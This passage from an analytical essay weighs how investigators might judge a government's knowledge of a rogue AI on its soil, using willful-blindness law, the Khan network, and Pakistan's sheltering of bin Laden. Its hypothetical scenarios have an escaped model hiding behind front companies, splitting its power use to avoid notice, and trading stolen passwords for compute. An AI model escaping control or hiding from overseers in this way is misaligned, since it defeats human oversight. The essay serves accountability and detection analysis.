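Essén and Alvesson found that the managers treated people's abilities and responsibilities as beyond doubt, but treated the truth of the allegations and the consequences of acting on them as hopelessly uncertain. They also sought some information while avoiding more, so an inquiry could help them ignore the problem. Officials hosting a rogue AI could do the same. They might insist that the data center's operator is reputable and that another agency is responsible for the site, while describing the evidence of an escaped model as unclear and the effects of cutting its power as unpredictable. An audit that covered only the listed tenants would then let them say they had checked.

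Most ignorance in a government is different. Alvesson and colleagues point out that people at work have to ignore many things, and that it is seldom clear exactly what someone in a given job ought to know. They also treat willful ignorance as something that varies in degree and changes over time. A ministry that misses one power reading among ten thousand probably couldn't pay attention to them all.

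The best way to tell inattention from avoidance is to compare how the same office handles similar signals elsewhere. If it leaves every unexplained power load uninvestigated for a year, it is probably overworked or badly run. If it investigates all of them within a month except those at one site, someone has probably chosen not to look there. Husak and Callender's requirement that the means of finding out be reliable, quick and ordinary also helps, because declining to read a meter is much stronger evidence of avoidance than declining to take apart a national data center industry. But the result can change as warnings build up, and a government may slide from inattention into avoidance without anyone deciding to.

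### When only part of the state knows

In disputes over whether a state knew whom it was sheltering, people often claim that one service or faction knew while the leadership did not. Some have suggested, for example, that a secret cell in Pakistani intelligence protected Osama bin Laden. International law generally treats the acts of a state's organs as the state's own, but this does not establish what the leadership knew.

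Under the collective knowledge doctrine, American courts can add up what different people in a company know. The best-known statement of the doctrine is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On thirty-one occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that from a single teller by presenting several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported the withdrawals only after it received a grand jury subpoena in 1985.

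The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew them all. The bank objected that this would convict it of having poor internal communications. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their employees and should not be able to plead innocence because no single person had put the pieces together.

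The jury still had to find that the bank had acted willfully. Jurors could find this if an employee had willfully failed to file a report, or if the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference". They were to judge indifference by what the bank had done to inform its staff of the rules, check their compliance and respond to warnings. So they could not convict the bank on its scattered knowledge alone, but also needed evidence of how it had behaved.

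Critics say the doctrine creates a guilty mind out of innocent ones. The lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that the cases cited for it do not really support it. The evidence in the Bank of New England case gives their argument some support. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately did not file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". If the jury believed this, it did not need to combine what different employees knew. But the jury acquitted that head teller of aiding the offense, which leaves some doubt about what it believed. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let a jury combine the innocent knowledge of different employees to find that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

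The doctrine would fit states even less well than companies. In almost any country hosting a rogue AI, the grid operator would know how much power the site used, the customs service would know about the imported chips, and the tax office would know that the tenant was a shell company. If these facts were added together, nearly every host would count as knowing, and almost none would count as unable to detect the AI. States also keep their services apart for good reasons, such as protecting secret sources and preventing the police from reading everyone's tax records.

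Sarch's proposal for companies is more useful. He would attribute knowledge to a company when its employees culpably keep others in the company ignorant. Applied to a state, this test depends on why the government never combined the information it held. A grid operator and a customs service that have never exchanged data may be badly organized, but neither has hidden anything from the other. If instead the two met weekly, and an official ended the meetings after one of them mentioned an escaped model, that official prevented the government from finding out.

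### What philosophers mean by group knowledge

On the simplest philosophical account, a group knows something when most of its members do, or most of those in charge. Margaret Gilbert argues instead that a group believes something only if its members jointly commit to it as a body, whatever each thinks in private. Every minister in a cabinet might privately suspect that the country is hosting a rogue AI, and all might tacitly agree never to raise it. The cabinet would then suspect it on the simple account but not on Gilbert's. An investigator should prefer the simple account, since otherwise ministers could keep their government innocent by never discussing the subject.

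Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown that a group's conclusion can depend on how it votes. Suppose a committee of three officials will conclude that a data center houses an escaped model if the power load is unexplained and the leaked computer logs are genuine. The first official accepts both points, the second accepts only that the load is unexplained, and the third accepts only that the logs are genuine. If they vote on each point separately, both pass two to one, which implies that the model is there, but if they vote directly on whether it is there, the answer is no by two to one. Whoever chooses the procedure can therefore determine what the committee finds without changing any official's mind.

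Philosophers also disagree about whether a group knows information that it has stored but nobody is using. Alexander Bird argues that a community such as science can know something that no living person has in mind, as long as those who need it can find it. Jennifer Lackey objects that knowledge should be able to guide action, and that forgotten information cannot. Her objection seems right for a rogue AI, because an unread power reading in an archive does not enable anyone to switch off a machine. But if officials would ordinarily have retrieved the reading, and someone stopped them because of what it might show, the government has avoided knowing.

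A workable rule is that a government knows what the officials responsible for the matter know. It is willfully blind if those officials suspect the truth and keep the information from reaching them. If nobody would have pieced the information together even without that interference, the government is unable to detect the AI, although it may have been careless.

### A. Q. Khan's nuclear sales

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s until 2003, he and a network of foreign suppliers provided centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In February 2004 he confessed on Pakistani television and said the government had never authorized any of the transfers. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him directly.

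Khan later withdrew the confession. In 2008 he told reporters that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000 and that Musharraf must have known. The president's spokesman denied this. Former American officials have said that Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991, threatened to share nuclear technology with Iran, which Beg denied. In 2011 the *Washington Post* published a letter, supplied by Khan, in which a North Korean official appeared to describe payments to senior Pakistani officers. The officers called it a forgery. Khan had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, as did Musharraf in confining it to Khan.

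Khan may also have been able to hide a lot. The government gave him unusual freedom over his laboratory's money, travel and security because it valued secrecy and speed over supervision. Much of the network operated from Dubai and Malaysia, beyond the view of Pakistani officials.

Musharraf's memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), shows that he had suspicions well before Khan's confession. He writes of a report that North Korean nuclear experts, posing as missile engineers, were receiving secret briefings on centrifuges at Khan's laboratory. Khan denied it when Musharraf asked him. Musharraf also describes a search of an aircraft bound for North Korea that found nothing, and says he later learned that someone had tipped off Khan's people. He removed Khan from the laboratory in 2001 but made him a government adviser. In September 2003, George Tenet, the director of the CIA, showed him centrifuge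 drawings that had come from Pakistan.

If this account is true, Musharraf had a well-founded suspicion, and he was willfully blind only if he avoided confirming it. Merely asking the suspect and accepting his denial would have been a poor inquiry, but searching the aircraft was a real attempt to find out. After Tenet's visit, Pakistani investigators questioned laboratory staff and obtained Khan's confession within five months. They had better evidence by then, but a military ruler could probably have ordered the same interviews in 2001. Even if the memoir is entirely accurate, Musharraf may therefore have been willfully blind in the last years of the network.

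Khan may have acted alone in supplying some customers but not others. Pakistani officials seem most likely to have known about his dealings with North Korea, because Pakistan was buying missiles from it and the two governments were already moving military cargo between them. There is less reason to suspect that the leadership knew about the sales to Libya, which his network supplied largely from workshops outside Pakistan. Similarly, a government could be a partner of one copy of a rogue AI and unable to detect another.

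### Ayman al-Zawahiri in Kabul

On July 31, 2022, an American drone strike killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, on the balcony of a house in Kabul. The Taliban had controlled the city for less than a year. American officials said that senior members of the Haqqani network, a powerful Taliban faction led by the acting interior minister, Sirajuddin Haqqani, had known he was there, and that they moved his family and restricted access to the house after the strike. On August 4, the Taliban said they had no information about Zawahiri's arrival or stay in Kabul and had ordered an investigation. They later said they had found no body.

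The American claim and the Taliban denial could both be true if only the Haqqani faction knew and "the Taliban" meant the leadership in Kandahar. But this would not help the Taliban much if Haqqani, the interior minister, was among those who knew. An interior minister commands the police and has authority to act against a wanted man in the capital, so his knowledge counts as the government's. The case looks different if only his subordinates were involved, and the public American statement referred to senior Haqqani figures without giving the evidence about each of them.

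The leadership also had reason to be suspicious. The Haqqanis' ties to al-Qaeda went back decades, and in July 2022 United Nations monitors reported that Zawahiri was alive and communicating freely, and that he had seemed more comfortable since the Taliban takeover. In the 2020 Doha Agreement, the Taliban had promised the United States not to host groups that threatened it. That promise gave the leaders both a duty to check and a reason to prefer not to find out, though it is unknown whether they avoided checking.

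Khan ran a laboratory and answered to the government, so officials above him could have been unaware of what he was doing, whereas Haqqani was part of the government. Khan could have stopped his own sales, but he had no authority over how the state responded to them.

### A ministry that does not audit its own intelligence service

Suppose a digital ministry has the power to audit any large data center in its country. The country's foreign intelligence service runs one, which the ministry has never audited because the work there is secret. A developer abroad then announces that a copy of its best model has escaped. The grid operator tells the minister that the service's data center has almost doubled its power use since that week. The minister decides not to audit the data center.

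The power use is a reason for suspicion, but the service may have bought new chips. On this evidence the minister has little basis for believing that the model is probably there, so the *Global-Tech* test would not be met. The decision procedure could still classify the ministry as willfully blind, depending on what the minister does next. Secrecy may justify keeping the ministry's auditors out of the building, as Hellman's argument allows, but it does not justify leaving the question unanswered. The minister could send the figures to the prime minister and ask for an inspector with the right security clearance, in which case the ministry would not be avoiding knowledge. It would be willfully blind if the minister instead told the grid operator to stop reporting on that site.

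The intelligence service may know much more, because its director may have let the model use the chips in return for stolen passwords. Whether that makes the government a partner depends on the director's place in the state. In most countries the director answers to a prime minister or president, whom the director may have deceived, as Khan may have deceived Musharraf. If the director is in practice one of the country's rulers, as Haqqani was, the government became a partner when the director accepted the first password.

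Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the grid operator's figures and what the director knew would both count as the state's knowledge, and the prime minister's ignorance would be irrelevant. A better question is why the prime minister did not know. If the site's exemption from audits began twenty years ago, before anyone had thought about escaped models, the leadership has been careless at most. If the prime minister created the exemption the week after the developer's announcement, it looks like an attempt to avoid finding out.

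A foreign government with evidence about the site should therefore take it to the prime minister. The ministry can truthfully reply that it does not audit the intelligence service, but the prime minister can order an inspection. If the prime minister receives credible evidence and does not order one, to avoid confirming that evidence, the leadership is willfully blind as well.

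## What Pakistan knew about bin Laden

Early on May 2, 2011, US Navy SEALs flew into Pakistan and killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, in the town of Abbottabad. He had lived there for almost six years, less than a mile from the country's leading military academy. Pakistan's government denied knowing he was there. Others have argued that Pakistani intelligence was protecting him, that the generals knew and were waiting for the right moment to trade him, or that officials preferred not to look. Leaks, memoirs and captured documents have narrowed the dispute over the past fifteen years, but they haven't settled it.

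The dispute is mostly about what a few soldiers knew. In practice, the army chief and the head of Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the main military intelligence agency, were the people who could have ordered bin Laden's arrest. Pervez Musharraf was both president and army chief when bin Laden moved in. General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani ran the ISI at that time and became army chief in 2007, and Lieutenant General Ahmed Shuja Pasha headed the ISI from 2008. Civilian ministers mattered much less. Hashim's *Bin Laden raid reveals ‘state failure’* reports that the defense minister learned of the raid from the news and from his daughter, who phoned from New York. The Americans called Kayani, who told the civilian government several hours later.

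### The house in Abbottabad

Bin Laden entered Pakistan in mid-2002, after escaping American forces at Tora Bora in Afghanistan. Al Jazeera's *Leaked report shows Bin Laden’s ‘hidden life’* (2013) traces his route from the tribal areas to the Swat Valley, where he stayed with two brothers who were his guards and couriers. A traffic policeman there stopped his car for speeding, did not recognize him without his beard and let him go. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks, visited bin Laden in Swat and was captured a month later. Bin Laden then left for Haripur, where he spent two years in a rented house before moving to Abbottabad in August 2005.

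One of the brothers had bought the land in July 2004 under a false name. According to Hashim, he used a handwritten identity card, a type the government had already replaced with computerized ones, and nobody checked it. The household later added a third storey and 18-foot walls without permission. No inspector came, and the owners paid no property tax. A government survey listed the house as uninhabited, although as many as 27 people lived there. The house had four electricity meters and four gas meters, so each account looked like a small family's. A rogue AI's front companies could hide a large power load in the same way, by dividing it among several customers.

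The household had no telephone or internet connection, burned its own trash and received no visitors. Bin Laden hid even from others in the compound. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the builders had arranged the house so that one courier's children could not see him. ABC News' *Leaked Osama Bin Laden Report Accuses Pakistani Officials of 'Gross Incompetence'* says that a girl who lived there knew him as "miskeen baba", or poor father, and that a courier told her bin Laden never went to the market because he could not afford anything.

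The ISI had pursued other wanted men in the town. In 2003 it raided a building about two kilometers from the site of bin Laden's compound but failed to catch Abu Faraj al-Libi, an al-Qaeda commander. In January 2011 it captured Umar Patek, who had organized the 2002 Bali bombings, in a house three kilometers from bin Laden's. Senior soldiers also visited the area often. WEKU (2011), an American public radio station, reported that Kayani spoke at the academy a week before the raid that killed bin Laden and that the American general David Petraeus had been there in February 2010.

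The CIA found the house in 2010 by following one of the couriers. It did not warn Pakistan about the raid because its director, Leon Panetta, feared that the Pakistanis "might alert the targets", Inter Press Service (2011) reported. The American force spent about three hours in Pakistani territory, and Pakistan's first fighter jets took off 24 minutes after it left.

### The Abbottabad Commission

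Pakistan's parliament called for an inquiry into how bin Laden had lived in the country undetected and how the American force that came for him had also escaped detection. Bergen (2013), an American journalist and biographer of bin Laden, described this as a double humiliation. The government appointed a four-member commission led by Javed Iqbal, a Supreme Court judge. The Express Tribune (2011) named the other members as Abbas Khan, a retired police officer; Ashraf Jehangir Qazi, a diplomat; and Nadeem Ahmed, a retired general. The newspaper reported that Ahmed had already said publicly that he did not believe the army or its intelligence services had sheltered bin Laden, and that commentators criticized him for it.

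The commissioners had to establish whether Pakistan's failures came from incompetence or complicity. They interviewed 201 people, held 52 hearings and made seven field visits (Walsh, 2013, *Leaked Report Cites Pakistan's Failings before US Killed Osama Bin Laden*). They questioned bin Laden's widows and Pasha, although serving ISI chiefs rarely appear before civilian panels. American officials refused to cooperate. The commissioners also got no testimony from the president, the prime minister or Kayani, who had run the ISI when bin Laden came to Abbottabad.

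Iqbal handed the report to the prime minister in January 2013, and the government kept it secret. Al Jazeera published a leaked copy on July 8 with one of its 336 pages missing. That page held part of Pasha's testimony and was missing from every copy Al Jazeera obtained. Pakistan's telecoms regulator blocked the broadcaster's website within hours of publication.

The commissioners found "culpable negligence and incompetence at almost all levels of government". They coined the term "Governance Implosion Syndrome" for a state whose offices had largely stopped functioning, and compared the Intelligence Bureau, the main civilian intelligence agency, to a post office. A revenue official told them that failing to verify a land buyer's identity was not unusual. Police officers of every rank, up to the provincial chief, said the house had never stood out.

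The commissioners were hardest on the ISI. It had taken over counterterrorism without clear instructions from the government, and police said it told them nothing about the wanted men it pursued in Abbottabad. Dawn reported that after the raid the ISI did not try to trace the houses where bin Laden had lived earlier, and kept other agencies from investigating properly. The head of Military Intelligence, a separate army agency, admitted that nobody had followed up Patek's arrest. The commissioners considered this worse than negligence.

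The Abbottabad Commission had no conclusive evidence that any present or former official had belonged to bin Laden's support group, according to The Hindu. But it thought he had stayed so long, and moved so often, that it could not rule out "plausibly deniable" help from people "outside formal structures of the intelligence establishment", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Pakistan failure to detect bin Laden condemned by report*. It suspected rogue officers or retired soldiers. The head of Military Intelligence denied that the agencies had any rogue elements, but the army's adjutant general conceded that some retired officers could have been involved, according to Gateway House's *What the Abbottabad report reveals*.

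The Commission's finding therefore amounts to inability to detect for Pakistan's leaders, with possible partnership by a few people acting without them. The reliability of the finding about the leaders depends on how thoroughly the commissioners investigated. Newsweek Pakistan argued that they had avoided unwelcome leads, including a militant training camp at Mansehra, about 20 kilometers away. It read the phrase "a grave complicity may or may not have been involved" as a compromise between members who disagreed. *Abbottabad raid* (Zaman, 2013) reports that the commissioners also declined to name those responsible because "it is obvious who they are".

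The Abbottabad Commission's treatment of one witness shows both its skepticism and the limits of that skepticism. Major Amir Aziz, a serving army officer who lived close to bin Laden, testified reluctantly. According to Dawn's *Excerpts from Abbottabad Commission report* (2013), he said that the ISI had raided the compound during its construction and exchanged fire with people there. If so, the agency knew about the house before bin Laden moved in. The ISI replied that the raid was two kilometers away. Aziz may have been confused, since the raid in search of al-Libi happened before the land was bought.

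Aziz also described visits by Saeed Iqbal, a retired lieutenant colonel who had once worked for the ISI. Iqbal drove a bulletproof car and took photographs from Aziz's roof. Pasha told the Commission that Iqbal fitted the profile of a CIA recruit, but the ISI assured the commissioners that neither Iqbal nor Aziz had played any part in the American operation. The commissioners called this conclusion "somewhat strange" because Iqbal had left Pakistan immediately after the raid. They also questioned Aziz's reliability. They had no independent way to check the ISI's answers, and they left both matters open.

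### Ordinary neglect or deliberate avoidance

Most of the irregularities at bin Laden's house were common in Pakistan, though together they look damning. Tankel (2013), in *Unpacking the Abbotabad Commission Report*, points out that fewer than 10 percent of Pakistanis paid taxes, and that false identity cards and tampering with electricity were widespread. The head of the local authority admitted negligence but said that illegal building was common in the area. The offices responsible seem to have treated bin Laden's house much as they treated others, which suggests inattention. Their failures are very weak evidence about what Kayani or Pasha knew.

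The ISI's conduct is harder to explain. It said it stopped looking for bin Laden in 2005, the year he moved to Abbottabad. Its officials told the Commission that the CIA had stopped sharing information, which they took as a sign that the Americans also thought he was dead or inactive. Yet he kept releasing recordings, and experts authenticated one as late as January 2011. The commissioners thought an agency working in its own country should have been able to search without the CIA's help.

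Foreign officials had also said repeatedly that bin Laden was in Pakistan. In a passage that The Century Foundation quotes, the Commission found that nobody at any level of government had "systematically checked out or discussed" these claims. This is the best evidence for willful blindness. If the government suspected he was somewhere in Pakistan, it could have been avoiding the truth even if it had no suspicions about Abbottabad in particular.

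Pakistan also had reasons to avoid finding bin Laden. If the ISI found him, Pakistan would have to hand him over and anger his allies, or keep him and risk a break with Washington. Tankel notes that bin Laden was mainly an American concern and that other militants in Pakistan had already benefited from "benign neglect". Many officials believed that groups they left alone would not attack them. One witness told the Commission that having militants' families in Abbottabad protected the town from suicide bombings.

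Some evidence suggests that the ISI was not avoiding bin Laden. It hunted other al-Qaeda men within walking distance of his house, which would have been risky if it wanted not to find him. It had also received false American leads placing him in four other cities, which would have made further claims easier to dismiss in good faith. Between 2009 and November 2010, the CIA gave the ISI four phone numbers without saying whose they were. According to Dawn, the ISI monitored them and reported back, but this is weak evidence because the ISI could not have known which numbers to neglect.

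The ISI was willfully blind if its leaders closed the file on bin Laden because they thought he might well be alive in Pakistan and did not want to find him. If they honestly thought he was dead, they were careless and the state was unable to detect him. No internal document about the decision, and no witness to it, has come to light.

### Carlotta Gall's special desk

Carlotta Gall, who reported on Afghanistan and Pakistan for the *New York Times*, made the best-known case for partnership in her book *The Wrong Enemy* (2014). A source inside the Pakistani establishment told her that the ISI had a special desk to handle bin Laden. The officer who ran it handled no one else, made his own decisions and did not report to a superior. Almost everyone at the agency could therefore deny that the desk existed, but the source said the top military commanders knew about it. Two former senior American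 officials told Gall that this was consistent with their own conclusions.

Gall also reported that a Pakistani official had told her the United States had direct evidence that Pasha knew where bin Laden was. She guessed that the Americans had intercepted a phone call by Pasha or about him.

The desk would explain how bin Laden stayed safe for so long, and the ISI had worked with militants through deniable officers for decades. But the claim comes from one unnamed person. Nobody has identified the officer in charge or published an order, a record of a payment or the intercepted call. Gall acknowledged that two years of reporting had otherwise produced mainly circumstantial evidence. The lack of documents neither refutes nor supports her account, since there would be none if the desk was designed to leave no trace or if it never existed.

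On this account, Pakistan was bin Laden's partner if the commanders knew of the desk. If they didn't, only the officer and any helpers were partners. The leadership would then be willfully blind if it had set up the arrangement to avoid learning what the officer did, or unable to detect bin Laden if the officer had deceived it.

### Seymour Hersh's prisoner

Seymour Hersh, the American journalist known for his reporting on the My Lai massacre in Vietnam (Hussain, *On Seymour Hersh's theory*, 2015), rejected nearly the whole official story in his 2015 London Review of Books article, *The Killing of Osama bin Laden*. He relies mainly on an unnamed retired senior American intelligence official. Hersh writes that the ISI had held bin Laden prisoner in Abbottabad since 2006 and that Saudi Arabia paid for his upkeep. By his account, the CIA learned of this in 2010 when a former Pakistani intelligence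 officer walked into the US embassy and offered the secret in exchange for the reward.

Kayani and Pasha then supposedly agreed to let the SEALs in. Under the supposed deal, Washington would wait about a week and then announce that a drone had killed bin Laden in the mountains, but President Obama revealed the raid the same night. This account would explain why Pakistan's forces did not respond and why its generals were so embarrassed.

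Some details of Hersh's account have partial support. Gall wrote in 2015 that she too had heard of a Pakistani officer who gave bin Laden's location to the CIA. Pakistan's high commissioner in London claimed after the raid that it had happened "with our consent", though the Commission dismissed this as dishonest or absurd. Hersh identifies Major Aziz, the reluctant neighbor, as an army doctor whom the ISI had moved nearby to treat bin Laden. But Aziz told the Commission that he and his son often discussed whether bin Laden could really have lived there so long, which could have been either real puzzlement or an attempt to hide his role.

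The central claims are much weaker. If Pakistan already held bin Laden and had agreed to give him up, it could have handed him over quietly. Bergen made this objection when the article appeared. Hersh's drone story answers it only in part, because a quiet handover followed by the same false announcement would have made a helicopter assault beside a military academy unnecessary. The Commission heard a more ordinary explanation for the lack of resistance from air force officers, who testified that their low-level radar was on peacetime deployment and was not active along the Afghan border.

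If Pakistan was holding bin Laden prisoner, its role does not fit neatly into any of the positions. Partnership is the closest, because Pakistan would have housed him, hidden him from the Americans and, according to Hersh's source, used him as leverage over al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The difference between imprisonment and partnership would matter more for an AI, because a government that captured an escaped model and fully controlled it would have stolen the model and would no longer be hosting a rogue AI.

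### Asad Durrani and other former officials

Asad Durrani, a retired general who once headed the ISI, was the most prominent Pakistani to support the view that the state knew. In a February 2015 interview, he said that Pakistan had most likely sheltered bin Laden (Al Jazeera, 2015). He allowed that the ISI might not have known, as it claimed, but thought it more likely that it did and would have planned to reveal bin Laden's location when it could get something in return.

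This reasoning requires only tolerance, meaning that officials know where the fugitive is and leave him there until he is worth trading. If they also arranged the shelter, it becomes partnership. Durrani understood how ISI officers think, but he had led the agency only from 1990 to 1992 and was offering an assessment rather than a firsthand account. Relations with Washington also went through several crises while bin Laden lived in Abbottabad, yet no evidence has emerged that Pakistan ever tried to negotiate such a trade.

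Ziauddin Butt, another former ISI chief, told Gall that he thought Musharraf had arranged the hiding place. He had no proof, and he later said in the Pakistani press that he had been misunderstood. But in 2019 Imran Khan, then prime minister, told Fox News that the ISI had given the CIA the initial lead through a phone connection. If that lead came from monitoring the unexplained numbers, the ISI could have provided it without any Pakistani official knowing where bin Laden was.

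Farhatullah Babar, President Asif Ali Zardari's spokesman in 2011, published a memoir in 2025. He writes that politicians at the presidency were completing a power-sharing agreement at about 1:30 a.m., while the SEALs were at the house, according to The News' *A deal was being sealed in Presidency when US Navy SEALs raided*. He describes shock and paralysis afterward and argues that the Commission made scapegoats of Zardari and of Husain Haqqani, Pakistan's ambassador in Washington, as The Tribune's *Shock, confusion and paralysis reigned* reports. Babar was loyal to Zardari, but the defense minister's phone call from his daughter also suggests that civilian leaders were surprised. Since the army told civilians little, their surprise is little evidence of what Kayani and Pasha knew.

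### What American officials found

American officials suspected that someone had helped bin Laden but did not produce evidence that Pakistan's leaders knew. Obama said within days of the raid that bin Laden must have had a support network in Pakistan, but that he did not know whether it included government officials. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, said he thought somebody had known, but that he had seen no evidence that the senior leadership did and some evidence that it did not. Panetta later said he had always felt that someone in authority must have had an idea, though he had no proof.

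American officials take a position close to the Abbottabad Commission's, that Pakistan's leaders were unable to detect bin Laden but people lower down may have been partners in hiding him. The Americans had better means of finding out than the commissioners did. While the CIA was watching the house, it looked and listened for signs of official Pakistani help and found none, according to WEKU. Bergen has reported that American agencies also monitored senior Pakistani officials after the raid and concluded from their reactions that they had not known bin Laden was there.

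The surveillance of the house lasted only months, though, and would have missed any help that ended earlier. If an official had approved the land purchase in 2004 and never contacted the household again, there would have been nothing to overhear in 2010. The American government also had an incentive not to accuse Pakistan's generals, because it still needed the country's roads to supply its troops in Afghanistan. But it had an incentive to suspect them too, because their guilt would have justified not telling them about the raid in advance.

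The most concrete lead came from phone numbers that the SEALs recovered. These suggested that bin Laden's courier had been in touch with the militant group Harkat-ul-Mujahideen, according to Brookings' *Pakistan's Osama bin Laden Report*. The ISI had helped create the group in the 1980s to fight India, and the group's leader, Fazlur Rehman Khalil, lived openly on the edge of Islamabad. American analysts also traced calls from Harkat members to ISI officers.

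The ISI could have looked after bin Laden through Harkat, which would be indirect partnership, or heard about him from Harkat and done nothing. But Harkat members had other business with the ISI, and they could have helped bin Laden, an old ally, without telling the agency. The American officials who described the calls between Harkat and the ISI to the *New York Times* in 2011 said the calls were not necessarily about bin Laden and did not prove that the ISI had protected him.

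### The captured letters

The SEALs took computers, storage devices and papers from the house, including bin Laden's correspondence with his deputies. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, published the first study of this material in May 2012, based on seventeen documents. It found references to trusted Pakistani "brothers" but no explicit reference to support from Pakistani institutions.

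Some letters show bin Laden taking precautions he would not have needed if officials had been protecting him. When relatives were leaving detention in Iran, he worried that an alert intelligence officer might follow them to his hiding place. He also feared American tracking, and The Express Tribune reported that in May 2010 he urged his deputy Atiyah Abd al-Rahman to be careful about arranging an interview with an Al Jazeera journalist. His fear of Pakistani officers weighs against partnership, but his fear of the Americans fits every theory, since he would have had reason to avoid their satellites even under the ISI's protection.

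The American government had chosen the seventeen documents, which were a tiny part of the collection. The CIA released hundreds of thousands more files in 2017. Nelly Lahoud, who had led the West Point study, went through almost 6,000 pages of al-Qaeda's internal communications for *The Bin Laden Papers* (2022). She found no sign that Pakistan had sheltered bin Laden and concluded that he was hiding from its authorities. Bergen agreed in his 2021 biography, *The Rise and Fall of Osama bin Laden*. Both accounts suggest that Pakistan was unable to detect him, and the larger sample makes it less likely that the 2012 selection concealed an alliance.

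The strongest passages concern the two brothers, who by early 2011 were exhausted by the risk and wanted to leave. Bin Laden agreed in writing to part from them and asked his associates to find a new companion who could pass as an ordinary Pakistani. A guest of the ISI would probably not have depended on two frightened couriers for housing, and it is hard to see how a prisoner could have planned to move out. Wholesale forgery seems very unlikely because the later releases are so large and contain so much about family business and internal quarrels, although Hersh disputes the official account of what the SEALs recovered.

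However, in a July 2010 letter, Atiyah told bin Laden that Pakistani intelligence had sent messages to al-Qaeda through trusted militants, among them Khalil. Al-Qaeda was offering to stop attacking Pakistan if Pakistan left it alone. American prosecutors made the letter public at a terrorism trial in New York in 2015. If Atiyah was right, the ISI could reach al-Qaeda's leaders and was prepared to discuss a truce, which would be a step toward tolerating the organization. But Atiyah wrote about the ISI as an enemy whose intentions he was trying to guess, and he mentioned no existing arrangement to protect bin Laden.

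Even a complete release of bin Laden's letters would show only what he knew, and he would not necessarily have known that someone was watching him. If an ISI officer had discovered the house in 2007 and decided to leave it alone, the officer would have had no reason to contact him. The letters are therefore good evidence against partnership but much weaker evidence against tolerance or willful blindness. Similarly, a rogue AI's recovered messages might show whether it was dealing with its host government, but not whether an official had noticed the machines and kept quiet.

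### Which positions the evidence excludes

The easiest explanation to rule out is that Pakistan was unable to stop bin Laden. His house was in a garrison town and had no security guards, so Pakistan's commanders could have arrested him if they had known he was there. Pasha did tell the Commission, "We are a very weak state, also a very scared state". The commanders might have feared reprisals after an arrest, but they had accepted that risk when they captured other senior al-Qaeda members.

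The other positions are harder to tell apart. The table shows how the main evidence bears on what the army chief and the head of the ISI knew and did. It does not cover what lower-ranking officers may have done.

| Evidence | Partnership | Tolerance | Willful blindness | Inability to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False identity card, unpaid tax, illegal building | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| House close to the military academy | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
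| ISI closes its file in 2005 | Fits, as a cover | Fits, as a cover | Fits well | Fits, if it thought he was dead |
| Courier's contacts with Harkat, and Harkat's with the ISI | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Bin Laden's precautions and search for a new companion | Strongly against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| An intercept showing that Pasha knew, if it exists | Fits | Fits | Excludes | Excludes |
| Intercepts showing that Kayani and Pasha were surprised to learn he was there, if accurate | Excludes | Excludes | Fits | Fits |

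The facts that most often persuade people of Pakistan's guilt, such as the high walls and the nearby academy, are in the first two rows and don't help distinguish between the positions. The army could have found it convenient to watch bin Laden near the academy, but it was also a strange place to hide him because American generals visited.

Partnership at the top is the least likely of the remaining positions, because the letters are evidence against it and the case for it relies heavily on anonymous sources. Tolerance is harder to dismiss, since the generals could have known where bin Laden was without his realizing it. In either case, though, they would have had to hide what they knew from American eavesdroppers. That leaves inability to detect and willful blindness. The ISI's failure to search after 2005 makes willful blindness a serious possibility, but the public record does not establish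 what its leaders suspected. A junior or retired officer could have helped bin Laden under either of these explanations.

The two kinds of intercept in the table would do most to settle the question, but they support opposite conclusions, and the American government has released neither. Bergen's account deserves more weight because it agrees with what Gates said publicly, whereas Gall inferred her intercept from a conversation with a Pakistani official.

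## Weighing the evidence for each position

Most of the evidence from Abbottabad fits several positions, so to decide how far a piece of evidence should change anyone's mind, an investigator has to compare how well it fits each one. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to calculate this. The investigator first gives each position a probability, called its prior. They then estimate the likelihood of the evidence under each position, which is how probable it would be if the state were the AI's partner, if it were tolerating the AI, and so on. Multiplying each prior by the matching likelihood, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the new probabilities.

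Evidence helps distinguish two positions only if it is more likely under one than the other. Even a fact that looks very sinister does not change the odds between tolerance and partnership if it is equally likely under both.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Investigators have traced a rogue AI to a data center in a country whose government says it did not know the AI was there. They start with probabilities of 5% for partnership, 15% for tolerance, 20% for willful blindness and 60% for inability to detect. They then discover that inspectors visited the site and ignored obvious irregularities. Later they obtain intercepted calls in which someone tells the country's leaders about the AI and they sound surprised to hear about it.

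| Position | Prior | Likelihood of ignored irregularities | Probability after irregularities | Likelihood of surprise | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership | 5% | 0.9 | 9% | 0.05 | 1% |
| Tolerance | 15% | 0.8 | 25% | 0.1 | 5% |
| Willful blindness | 20% | 0.7 | 29% | 0.5 | 28% |
| Inability to detect | 60% | 0.3 | 37% | 0.9 | 66% |

For partnership, the product is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The products for all four positions add up to 0.485, and 0.045 is about 9% of that.

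The ignored irregularities make it much more likely that the government is at fault, because they cut the probability that it was unable to detect the AI from 60% to 37%. But they barely help determine which kind of fault is involved, since lax inspection is almost as likely under willful blindness as under partnership. Partnership is still the least likely position.

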